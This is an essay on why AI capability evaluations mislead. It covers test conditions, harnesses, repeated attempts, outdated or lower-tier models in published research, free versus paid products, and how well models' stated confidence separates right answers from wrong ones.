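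Researchers have drawn large conclusions from asking models for judgments, the more demanding method. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models had low accuracy, changed their answers and tended to say yes. When Hu and colleagues compared probabilities on the same material, the models they tested scored at or near the maximum on most kinds of sentence, except those with one clause nested inside another, where people also did little better than chance.

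Dentella and colleagues objected that nobody can read probabilities off a person, so the comparison with people is unfair. They also hold that a sentence is either grammatical or not, whereas probabilities only rank one sentence above another. This is a good argument against saying that the models judge sentences as people do, but a weaker one against saying that they have learned to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, since they could hardly rank so many pairs correctly otherwise. But someone who asks a chatbot to check their grammar gets its answer, not its probabilities, so the lower score is the useful one for that person.

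Comparisons between people and models also go wrong when only the people get help with the task. Lakretz and colleagues tested verb agreement in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", where the model has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". GPT-2-XL scored below chance on the harder versions, and they concluded that models of its type were fundamentally limited. However, the human participants had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models received only the sentences.

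Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023 with DeepMind's Chinchilla, putting several example sentences before each question. According to Millière, Chinchilla then did better than the people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also went back to the human data and found that people were close to chance the first few times they met the difficult sentences, even after their training. Chinchilla was much larger than GPT-2-XL, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement, but the original conclusion about this type of model was wrong either way.

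### Too little room to compute

In a 2023 paper that Hu and Levy discuss, the linguist Roni Katzir argued that the distinction between performance and competence doesn't apply to language models. More time can help a person recover from a slip, but for a model, he wrote, "further time and resources are of no use". This was reasonable for models that answered immediately. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often succeed at tasks they fail when given less time to reason.

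A language model does a fixed amount of processing for each piece of text it produces. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that many problems with sequential steps can't be solved in a single round of this processing. Each piece of reasoning the model writes down gives it another round, which can build on earlier results.

Huginn-0125, an experimental model, can do extra rounds of computation without writing anything, by repeatedly refining its internal state. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars to make small lamps, and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big. After a few rounds, it gave "jars" the higher probability. After more rounds, with the question, prompt and model parameters unchanged, it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

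More computation only helps if computation is what the model lacks. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, varied three conditions at once. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models received the grids either as rows of numbers or as images, with low or medium reasoning effort, and with or without the ability to run Python code. These are the scores of OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025:

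| Form of the puzzle | Effort | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Low | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Numbers | Medium | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| Images | Low | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| Images | Medium | 5.6% | 29.2% |

People, who saw images, scored 73.0%. Depending on the form of the grids, a tester could have reported that o3 was slightly better than people at these puzzles or hopeless at them.

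When the puzzles were given as numbers, more reasoning effort added about nine points to o3's score, and Python made little difference. When they were given as images, more effort without Python didn't help, because o3 often got the size of the grid wrong and further reasoning didn't correct what it had misread. With Python, o3 could use image-analysis software to recover some of the missing information, and more effort then added 11 points. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words. For image puzzles, a substantial share of these rules captured the intended idea even though most of the finished grids were wrong, so the image scores underestimated how well the models had understood the puzzles.

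Tools can also lower a model's score. With Python, Claude Sonnet 4's score on the number version fell from 60.2% to 55.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 66.0% to 60.4%. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, so chance may account for part of these drops.

The effects are just as uneven in the models of 2026. A better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, but web access helped it solve only three more of the 50 physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. No standard correction can convert a score from one set of conditions to another, so the only way to find out how much a restriction lowers a score is to test the model with and without it.

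### Competing mechanisms inside the network

A model may also fail at a problem despite containing a mechanism that solves it, because another mechanism interferes. The evidence comes from small networks that researchers trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Because such a network does only one thing, researchers can examine its parts and identify the calculation it performs.

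Millière and Rathkopf describe two of these studies. Nanda and colleagues found that a network first memorises the sums in its training data and then develops a method that works for any sum. For a time it has both, and the memorised answers spoil its results on new sums until training removes those answers in a "cleanup" phase. Someone who tested the network just before the cleanup would wrongly conclude that it had learned no general method. Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can run several methods side by side, and that a rougher method can interfere with a better one.

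These experiments prove that this kind of hidden competence can exist, but they don't show how often it causes errors in a large commercial model, where nobody can list all the mechanisms involved in answering a question.

### The dispute over letter-string analogies

It is often hard to tell whether a change in a test's conditions removes an obstacle or does part of the task for the system. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued since 2023 over one such case, involving puzzles like this: if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

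Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles. It also did well on "digit matrices", grids of numbers with one entry missing. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without training for it. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the study with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the effects on the digit matrices.

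Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, so they tested it with a made-up alphabetical order. They argued that a system with a general ability should do about as well with the new order as with the ordinary one. On this task, GPT-3 did much worse than people.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new order with each puzzle. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. People and models both did badly on the hardest puzzles, with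 people solving 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

An even smaller change produced a similar result with the digit matrices. In the original puzzles, the missing number was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. But replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's score, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it depended on familiar material in general.

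Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new alphabets test something besides analogy. One of them begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends o p d i c s e. In one puzzle, b f z t changes to b f z n, and the task is to change p d i c in the same way. The letter t is in position 9 and n is in position 10, so the last letter has moved on by one. The letter c is in position 24 and s is in position 25, so the answer is p d i s. Webb and colleagues argued that solving the puzzle this way depends on counting along a list, which language models were known to do badly.

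To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It used the code to look up the positions of the letters, without being told to, and its results were then statistically indistinguishable from those of about 200 people. Without code, it did significantly worse than those people did. Of its remaining mistakes, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

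Lewis and Mitchell argued that a solver doesn't need to count, only to see which letter comes next in the list. They had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet. They also pointed out that code helped less with puzzles about sorting letters or repairing a sequence, where turning letters into numbers is less useful. Millière and Rathkopf, who side with Webb and colleagues, think people also have to keep track of steps along the alphabet but can do it easily by glancing back at the list.

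The experiment with code can't settle this, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told the plain version to give only the answer. The version with code could reason in writing first, and usually did. If it refused to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, they reran it until it answered. The improvement could have come from counting, from written reasoning or from both. Testing a version with written reasoning but no code would have helped to separate them.

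Lewis and Mitchell showed that when these models had to answer at once, they no longer succeeded after small changes that people hardly noticed. That is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-3 reasoned by analogy as well as students did. But Webb and colleagues showed that under different conditions GPT-4 solved the same kind of puzzle about as well as people, so the failures were not evidence of a general inability.

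All of these models are now obsolete. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solve the "next letter" puzzles after seeing two examples. They do worse when the first letter must be replaced by the one before it in the alphabet. One of them, a Gemma model, got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. So even within one simple family of puzzles, a model's score can depend heavily on which rule the tester picks.

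### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a similar challenge to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

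Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on the easiest puzzles. They did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but neither kind solved any of the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models began to write less, although they had not used up their budget. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity. People still cite the study when discussing whether AI can think as humans do, for example in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026).

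Within days, Alex Lawsen raised three objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short paper he wrote with the model Claude Opus. Long solutions didn't fit within the limit on answer length, and models sometimes wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. And models could write a program to print the moves for 15 discs when asked for that instead of the moves themselves.

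The objection about River Crossing is correct. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, six or more pairs cannot all get across, and the Apple team counted the models' failures on these impossible puzzles as errors. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

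The limit on length explains less than Lawsen suggested. If each move takes about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), the solution for ten discs takes about 10,000. The limit was 64,000, so the list of moves alone would not exceed it until 13 discs, and the models were failing before that. Their reasoning also counted toward the limit, but they had stopped well short of it.

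A simpler explanation for much of the collapse is that small errors add up. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will complete the puzzle 73% of the time with five discs, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. The graph would show a sudden collapse even though the model's ability to choose the next move stayed the same. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. Being unable to carry out a given procedure is also still a real weakness, but it is unreliability over many steps rather than an inability to reason about the puzzle.

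Later tests support parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that the length of the solution was no longer a problem. The models still struggled at around eight discs. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size are easier than they look, because they are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and then two pairs can cross and one pair can row back for the next, repeatedly.

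Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further by changing the harness. They asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and took repeated votes on each move, which removed nearly all the random errors. The system solved the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result shows that a model can execute a very long plan with this kind of support, but not that it could have devised the plan.

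The Apple study remains good evidence that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions unaided. It is poor evidence that they couldn't reason, and it doesn't show what a system can do with a program or a better harness.

### Help that raises a score

Testers should not always give models as much help as possible, because the help can supply part of the solution, and then the score will overestimate what the model can do.

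A prompt can give away the answer without the tester noticing. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 18 problems in which it had to choose which of two stories had the same pattern of cause and effect as a third. It got all 18 right when the correct story came first, but only 13 (72%) when the correct story came second. People scored 78% in either order. A tester who always put the correct story first would have reported that GPT-4 had a perfect score and did far better than people.

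The stories also contained a clue. In many problems, the correct story matched the original almost sentence by sentence, while the wrong one didn't. Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove the resemblance, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%. People's accuracy also fell, from 78% to 70%, so they had probably been using the same clue. With only 18 stories, it isn't clear that the model depended on it more than people did.

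Feedback can also give away the answer. If a user responds "that's wrong, try again" after every mistake, a system that guesses at random without repeating itself will solve any four-option question within four attempts, because the user, who knows the answer, rules out each wrong option.

Expert users do something similar, though less obviously. A mathematician working with a model may suggest a promising method, point out a faulty step or tell it to abandon an argument that isn't working. This guidance takes knowledge that the model may not have, and it doesn't show in the finished proof. If the report then says that "the AI" solved the problem, readers will expect the same result from a user who can't provide that guidance.

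Researchers can avoid this by publishing every prompt and correction, and by having someone without the expertise repeat the work. At the least, they can say who did what, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did for their network algorithm. Webb and colleagues reported that they had never told GPT-4 to use code or to pay attention to the positions of letters, which makes it more believable that the model found the method by itself.

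### Many attempts and one reported result

Models usually give different answers when someone asks the same question again, so the number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose a model tries each of five questions four times:

| Question | Correct attempts out of four |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |

The model was right in 11 of its 20 attempts, so its average accuracy (mean@4) is 55%. It solved four of the five questions at least once, so its pass@4 is 80%. A company could write in a press release that the model "solved 80% of the problems", even though a user who asked each question once would get a wrong answer almost half the time.

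Pass@4 is a fair measure only when someone can recognise the right answer. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can generate four attempts and keep the one that passes, so for her the model solves question 4. A patient who asks four times about a drug interaction and gets three wrong answers and one right one has no way to tell which is right.

With multiple-choice questions, pass@4 can make guessing look like ability. A system that picks one of four options at random has a mean@4 of 25% but a pass@4 of 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%.

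Even allowing a second attempt can change a model's score. Beger and colleagues' puzzles are modelled on the original ARC puzzles. The competition for those puzzles counts a puzzle as solved if either of two attempts is right, but Beger and colleagues counted a single attempt. A model with a 60% chance of solving each puzzle on each attempt would score 60% under their rule and 84% under the competition's.

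Testers can also overestimate a model by trying many prompts and reporting only the best score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and testers try 20 equally good prompts on a 50-question test. Each prompt's score will vary by about seven points through luck alone, and if the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will be about 63% on average. To avoid this, testers can choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

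Bias in a test matters less when it works against the tester's own conclusion. Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompts on the altered alphabets and used the format that gave the models their best results. That choice could only have made the models look better, and they still fell well short of people.

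## Old and weaker models taken to represent AI as a whole

Even a fair test of one model misleads people who read it as a result about AI in general. Both the models researchers test and the ones most people use are usually older or weaker than the best available, so this mistake mostly leads to underestimates. It leads to overestimates when the result comes from a system that ordinary users can't get.

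### Failures that outlive the models

Bowman described the problem in 2021, using a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang as his main example. Jia and Liang used a program to add misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system answers questions about a short passage. The additions didn't fool people, but the best system in the experiment fell from a score of 81 to 39 on one altered version and 50 on another.

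By 2019, a newer model called XLNet scored 89 on the original test and 69 and 77 on the altered versions. The misleading sentences still lowered its scores, but its error rate on the altered tests was about half that of the 2017 system. Yet in 2020 a prize-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

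More often, researchers study an old model themselves. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers analysing how language models work or fail, all from one 2021 conference. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, compared with two years at another conference later that year.

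The choice of model could completely change the result. On a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous pronouns, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, got 96% right. DeBERTa worked with almost the same software as BERT, so researchers could usually have added it to their experiments easily.

Bowman accepts that careful analysis takes time and that researchers may need an old model to reproduce an earlier effect. But he points out that developers deliberately repeat a success with each new generation of models, while nobody has the same reason to repeat a failure. Someone who reviews the research on a topic will therefore find the successes of the newest models next to the failures of models several years older, and may conclude that the successes aren't real.

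### The *Frontier Lag* audit

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, and found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They kept the 18,574 that reported a numerical result from testing at least one named language model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, coding or education. An AI model from the company DeepSeek sorted the papers, mostly from their titles and abstracts, and two people classified a sample themselves to check its work.

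To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150. For each paper they calculated:

gap = index of the best public model at the time of the test − index of the strongest model tested

The median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The best public model gained about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in research papers improved only about two-thirds as fast. In early 2026, the strongest model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

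In an estimated 52.5% of abstracts, the researchers drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models they had tested, and many readers would not notice the difference. This practice became more common over time. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example in which doctors test GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The doctors write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI" fails at it. Nobody has lied in this example, but readers aren't told which model was tested.

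The 52.5% figure is approximate, since relying on only one of the two human coders would make it 50.2% or 58.6%. It also includes papers that tested several leading models and so had better grounds for a general conclusion.

### Age, tier and missing settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three reasons why a test may not reflect the best AI of its time. The model may be old. It may come from a cheaper tier, when the same company already offered a stronger model of the same generation. Or the researchers may not report the settings they used, so nobody can tell how much of the model's ability they drew out.

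About 4,000 papers used a model from a lower tier, and the median difference from the stronger model was 12.63 points. That median is sensitive to small corrections. Most of the comparisons are between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and correcting GPT-4's release date by one day lowers it to 8.54. The difference also had to be positive, because Gringras and Salahshoor counted only papers for which a stronger model existed. The median measures how much the tier matters when researchers choose a weaker one, not how often they do so.

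The evidence that papers omit model settings is stronger. Among papers on reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether the model had reasoning switched on, and only 21.2% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain did so. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts stated whether the model had access to any.

These handicaps can compound. If a test falls short of the best possible setup in nine ways, and each cuts the remaining performance by 10%, the test will show only about 39% (0.9⁹) of what the best setup can do. If each cuts it by 5%, the test will show about 63%.

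Gringras and Salahshoor also work through an example with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which nine downgrades lower the score from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps come from direct measurements on that benchmark, and all three also involve a change to an older model. The other six are estimates from the nearest published comparisons. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how much a typical paper underestimates AI.

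Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, which they often aren't. In Beger and colleagues' tests, o3 solved 29.2% of image puzzles with medium effort and Python. It kept 19% of that score without Python, and 62% with low effort. If the two effects were independent, o3 would have solved about 3.5% of the puzzles with low effort and no Python. It solved 6.7%, because extra effort helped with these puzzles only when o3 had Python. With nine factors, such errors could become very large.

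### How large the gap is

The 10.45-point median depends heavily on a guess about when researchers ran their tests. They gave the date in only 18.4% of the full texts, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller, because the best model available then was weaker. The two researchers repeated the calculation with other assumptions. The last column converts the gap into months of progress by the best public model, at 12.5 points a year.

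| When the test took place | Median gap | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 | 14 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 10 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | 4 |
| On the date the researchers stated (746 papers) | 3.52 | 3 |

The 3.52 points in the last row is the only figure that doesn't rely on guessed dates. It may be lower because most tests take place well over 180 days before publication, or because researchers who record the date also take more care to use a recent model. The data can't separate these explanations, so the usual gap at the time of testing could be anywhere from about three to ten months of progress.

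For readers, though, the first row is the most useful, because it shows how far a paper's models are behind the best ones on the day it comes out, which is about 14 months. It doesn't matter to readers whether the researchers chose an old model or the journal took a year to publish. The gap keeps growing for as long as people cite the paper.

Gringras and Salahshoor counted an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, although by 2025 it was usually a newer model. When they adjusted for the date, the median fell from 10.45 to 9.01. However, the index uses each model's best result across different settings, so the gap leaves out any performance lost because researchers ran a model without reasoning or tools.

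*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) also found a growing lag. Across 11,628 publications, the average time from the release of the newest model in a study to the study's publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The lag was especially long for randomised trials, usually the most trusted evidence in medicine. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months for preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

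Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag to the choice of model rather than to the years that trials take. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still under development, trials lagged no more than other research.

That comparison is weaker than it seems. It includes only 22 trials, and the lag for a model family still under development appears to be measured from the family's latest release, so a slow trial that used an early version of GPT-4 would look almost up to date. A trial may also have begun with a current model that the developer abandoned before the results came out. The lag exists, but the study doesn't show that researchers could remove it just by choosing better models.

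### Whether old findings still hold

A finding about an old model may still be true of new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments, and they warn that a result isn't necessarily false because it came from a model well behind the frontier. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the strongest models available in November 2026, and it still often invented facts. Someone who had read in 2023 that language models state falsehoods with confidence would have been right to expect this. Only a new test can show whether a particular failure has disappeared, as BERT's did, or persisted.

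Gringras and Salahshoor compared the gaps in papers with negative and positive conclusions, which might differ if researchers who want to show that AI fails choose weak models to test. They found no significant difference, but the labels for "positive" and "negative" were not very reliable, so they could have missed a small effect. If the result is right, old models aren't just a problem in pessimistic research. A favourable paper about an old model can also lead readers to underestimate AI, because a newer model might do better still.

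Testing an older model is sometimes the right choice. A hospital that uses GPT-4o needs to know how well GPT-4o works, and it can't learn that by testing a newer model. The mistake is to use the result to answer a question about AI in general.

### Free and paid versions

Most people form their view of AI from using it or watching others use it, and few of them pay for it. KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to bank transactions. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1 billion in August, so about one user in 20 was a subscriber. Some of the others have access to paid versions through an employer or university.

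Free users have often had much weaker models. According to Fortune (2025), they first got an OpenAI reasoning model in August 2025, when GPT-5 launched. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% (Willison, 2025). Among Plus subscribers, it had risen from 7% to 24%, so before GPT-5 even most people who paid for the better models did not use them on a typical day.

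The improvement for free users didn't last. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model.

Which model people use also depends on how they access it. In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its text chat, although people naturally expect the AI they can talk with to be the smartest one. When asked, the voice model gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, but this one fits his view that the model dated from the time of GPT-4o.

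Willison was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had argued that two groups of people were judging different systems. One group had tried a free version the year before or seen videos of the voice mode failing at simple questions. The other used the latest paid models for programming, mathematics and research, and had watched them reorganise a large body of code in an hour. The Decoder reports that Karpathy thought these groups were talking past each other. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on his impression of social media. The subscription figures show which systems people can use but not what they conclude from them.

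Experts disagree about how much better the paid versions of AI systems are than the free ones. In Eadicicco's *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compares the free versions to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid ones to a seasoned intern. James Landay of Stanford sees little difference, partly because companies keep moving advanced features into their free versions.

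The gap between free and paid models depends on the task. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and improved the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol for subscribers. On the company's own financial, medical and legal questions, Luna gave 62% fewer answers with a factual error than the old free default did, and Sol gave 68% fewer. If 20 in 100 of the old model's answers had contained an error, Luna would have made errors in about eight and Sol in about six, a difference that a free user asking questions like these would hardly notice.

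Longer and harder tasks can show much bigger differences between models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reports OpenAI's scores on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Free users never had access to either model. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised the company for giving them none of its frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than what free users had before, which is true but doesn't make it a good guide to what frontier models can do.

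These differences don't show in product names. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), free and paying users got different models in October 2026, both called "GPT-6". The table combines the release notes with OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and the limits listed in Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*.

| ChatGPT plan | Usual model in chat | Access to GPT-6 Astra |
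|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | GPT-6 Luna | None |
| Plus ($20 a month) | GPT-6 Sol | Only in the separate Work and Codex tools |
| Pro ($100 a month) | GPT-6 Sol | Up to 50 chat messages a week |
| Pro ($200 a month) | GPT-6 Sol | Up to 200 chat messages a week |

Two people who both say that they tried GPT-6 may therefore have used models with very different abilities.

### Results from systems that few people can use

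The same table shows how people can overestimate the AI they use. Someone who reads about GPT-6 Astra's results and then opens the free version of ChatGPT will get answers from Luna. If they trust those answers because of Astra's results, they are overestimating Luna.

Even people with access to the right model may not use it at the setting that produced its reported score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index, but thezvi points out that it does so only at its "max" setting and ties with its main competitors one step lower. The max setting can also be expensive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at max by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose that comparison to make its own model look cheap, and thezvi saw no good reason to run Fable at max there. But the example shows how much a company or tester can spend on a score that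 few customers would pay to reproduce.

Some results are even further from ordinary use. Subscribers can't put a question to a swarm of agents like the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Laboratories may also report results from models they haven't released. These results can show what AI is able to do and what future products might offer, but people outside the laboratory can't try the models on their own questions. Gringras and Salahshoor left out papers that tested only unreleased models, and they measured every gap from the best public model. If a laboratory has a stronger unreleased model, the gap between published research and the best existing AI is larger than they found.

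Enthusiastic users can cause the same confusion. Eadicicco describes a viral essay from February 2026 in which the investor Matt Shumer said that AI threatened any job done at a computer. He based this partly on how well AI had built and tested an app for him, but was vague about the model and the app. He later told CNN that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex, a paid coding tool. A reader who tried to check his claims with a free chatbot would have been testing a different product.

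However, the cheaper model isn't always much worse. OpenAI reports that, with both at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. On OpenAI's own test of challenging everyday tasks, Sol did better than GPT-6 Astra, which had been the flagship less than three months earlier.

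## How well models know what they know

Someone who can't tell how good a model is may ask it how sure it is of an answer, or whether it can do a task. The reply will keep them from overestimating the model only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Most models are less confident when they are wrong, but the difference is too small to rely on.

### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

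As in the grammar tests, researchers can calculate how probable a model's answer was from the probabilities it gives to each piece of text, but many companies don't reveal those probabilities. The result also applies to only one wording of the answer. A model that always names the same city may split its probability between "NYC" and "New York City", and so look unsure. To avoid the wording problem, researchers can show the model an answer, ask whether it is true and read the probability of the word "True".

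Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which these percentages were usually between 80% and 100%. In its own tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 gave lower percentages when told to answer as a layman than as an expert, although they got about as many questions right. The percentage therefore depends partly on the role the user sets.

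Another way to check whether a model knows something is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Disagreement like this is a good warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because it can give the same wrong answer every time.

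### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To measure calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

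Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for answers and percentages together, its calibration error was 2.9 points on high-school biology, where it got 94.8% of the questions right. On expert-level chemistry it got 35.0% right, and the error was 48.5 points. They reduced the chemistry error to 16.1 points by asking the model, before it answered anything, how many of ten questions it could get right. But an estimate for ten questions together can't show which answers are wrong.

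Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

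Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions, and each gets the first seven right and the last three wrong:

| Answers | Result | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence | Model C's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 to 7 | Right | 70% | 60% | 95% |
| 8 | Wrong | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0 | 29 points |
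| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the three errors because it is the same for every answer. Model B is also perfectly calibrated, since it is right on four of the five answers it gives with 80% confidence and three of the five it gives with 60%. Of the 21 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Model B, the right answer has higher confidence in eight and ties in ten. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 13/21, or 0.62.

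Model C is badly calibrated, because the answers it gives with 85% confidence are all wrong. Yet a user who learned to ignore answers with confidence below 90% would avoid every error. Users can correct for poor calibration once they have seen enough of a model's results, but they can't correct for poor discrimination, because the confidence scores don't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

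### What it costs to avoid errors

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they don't know. Most of the published AUROC values it reviews for factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. The average in one study was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In another, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

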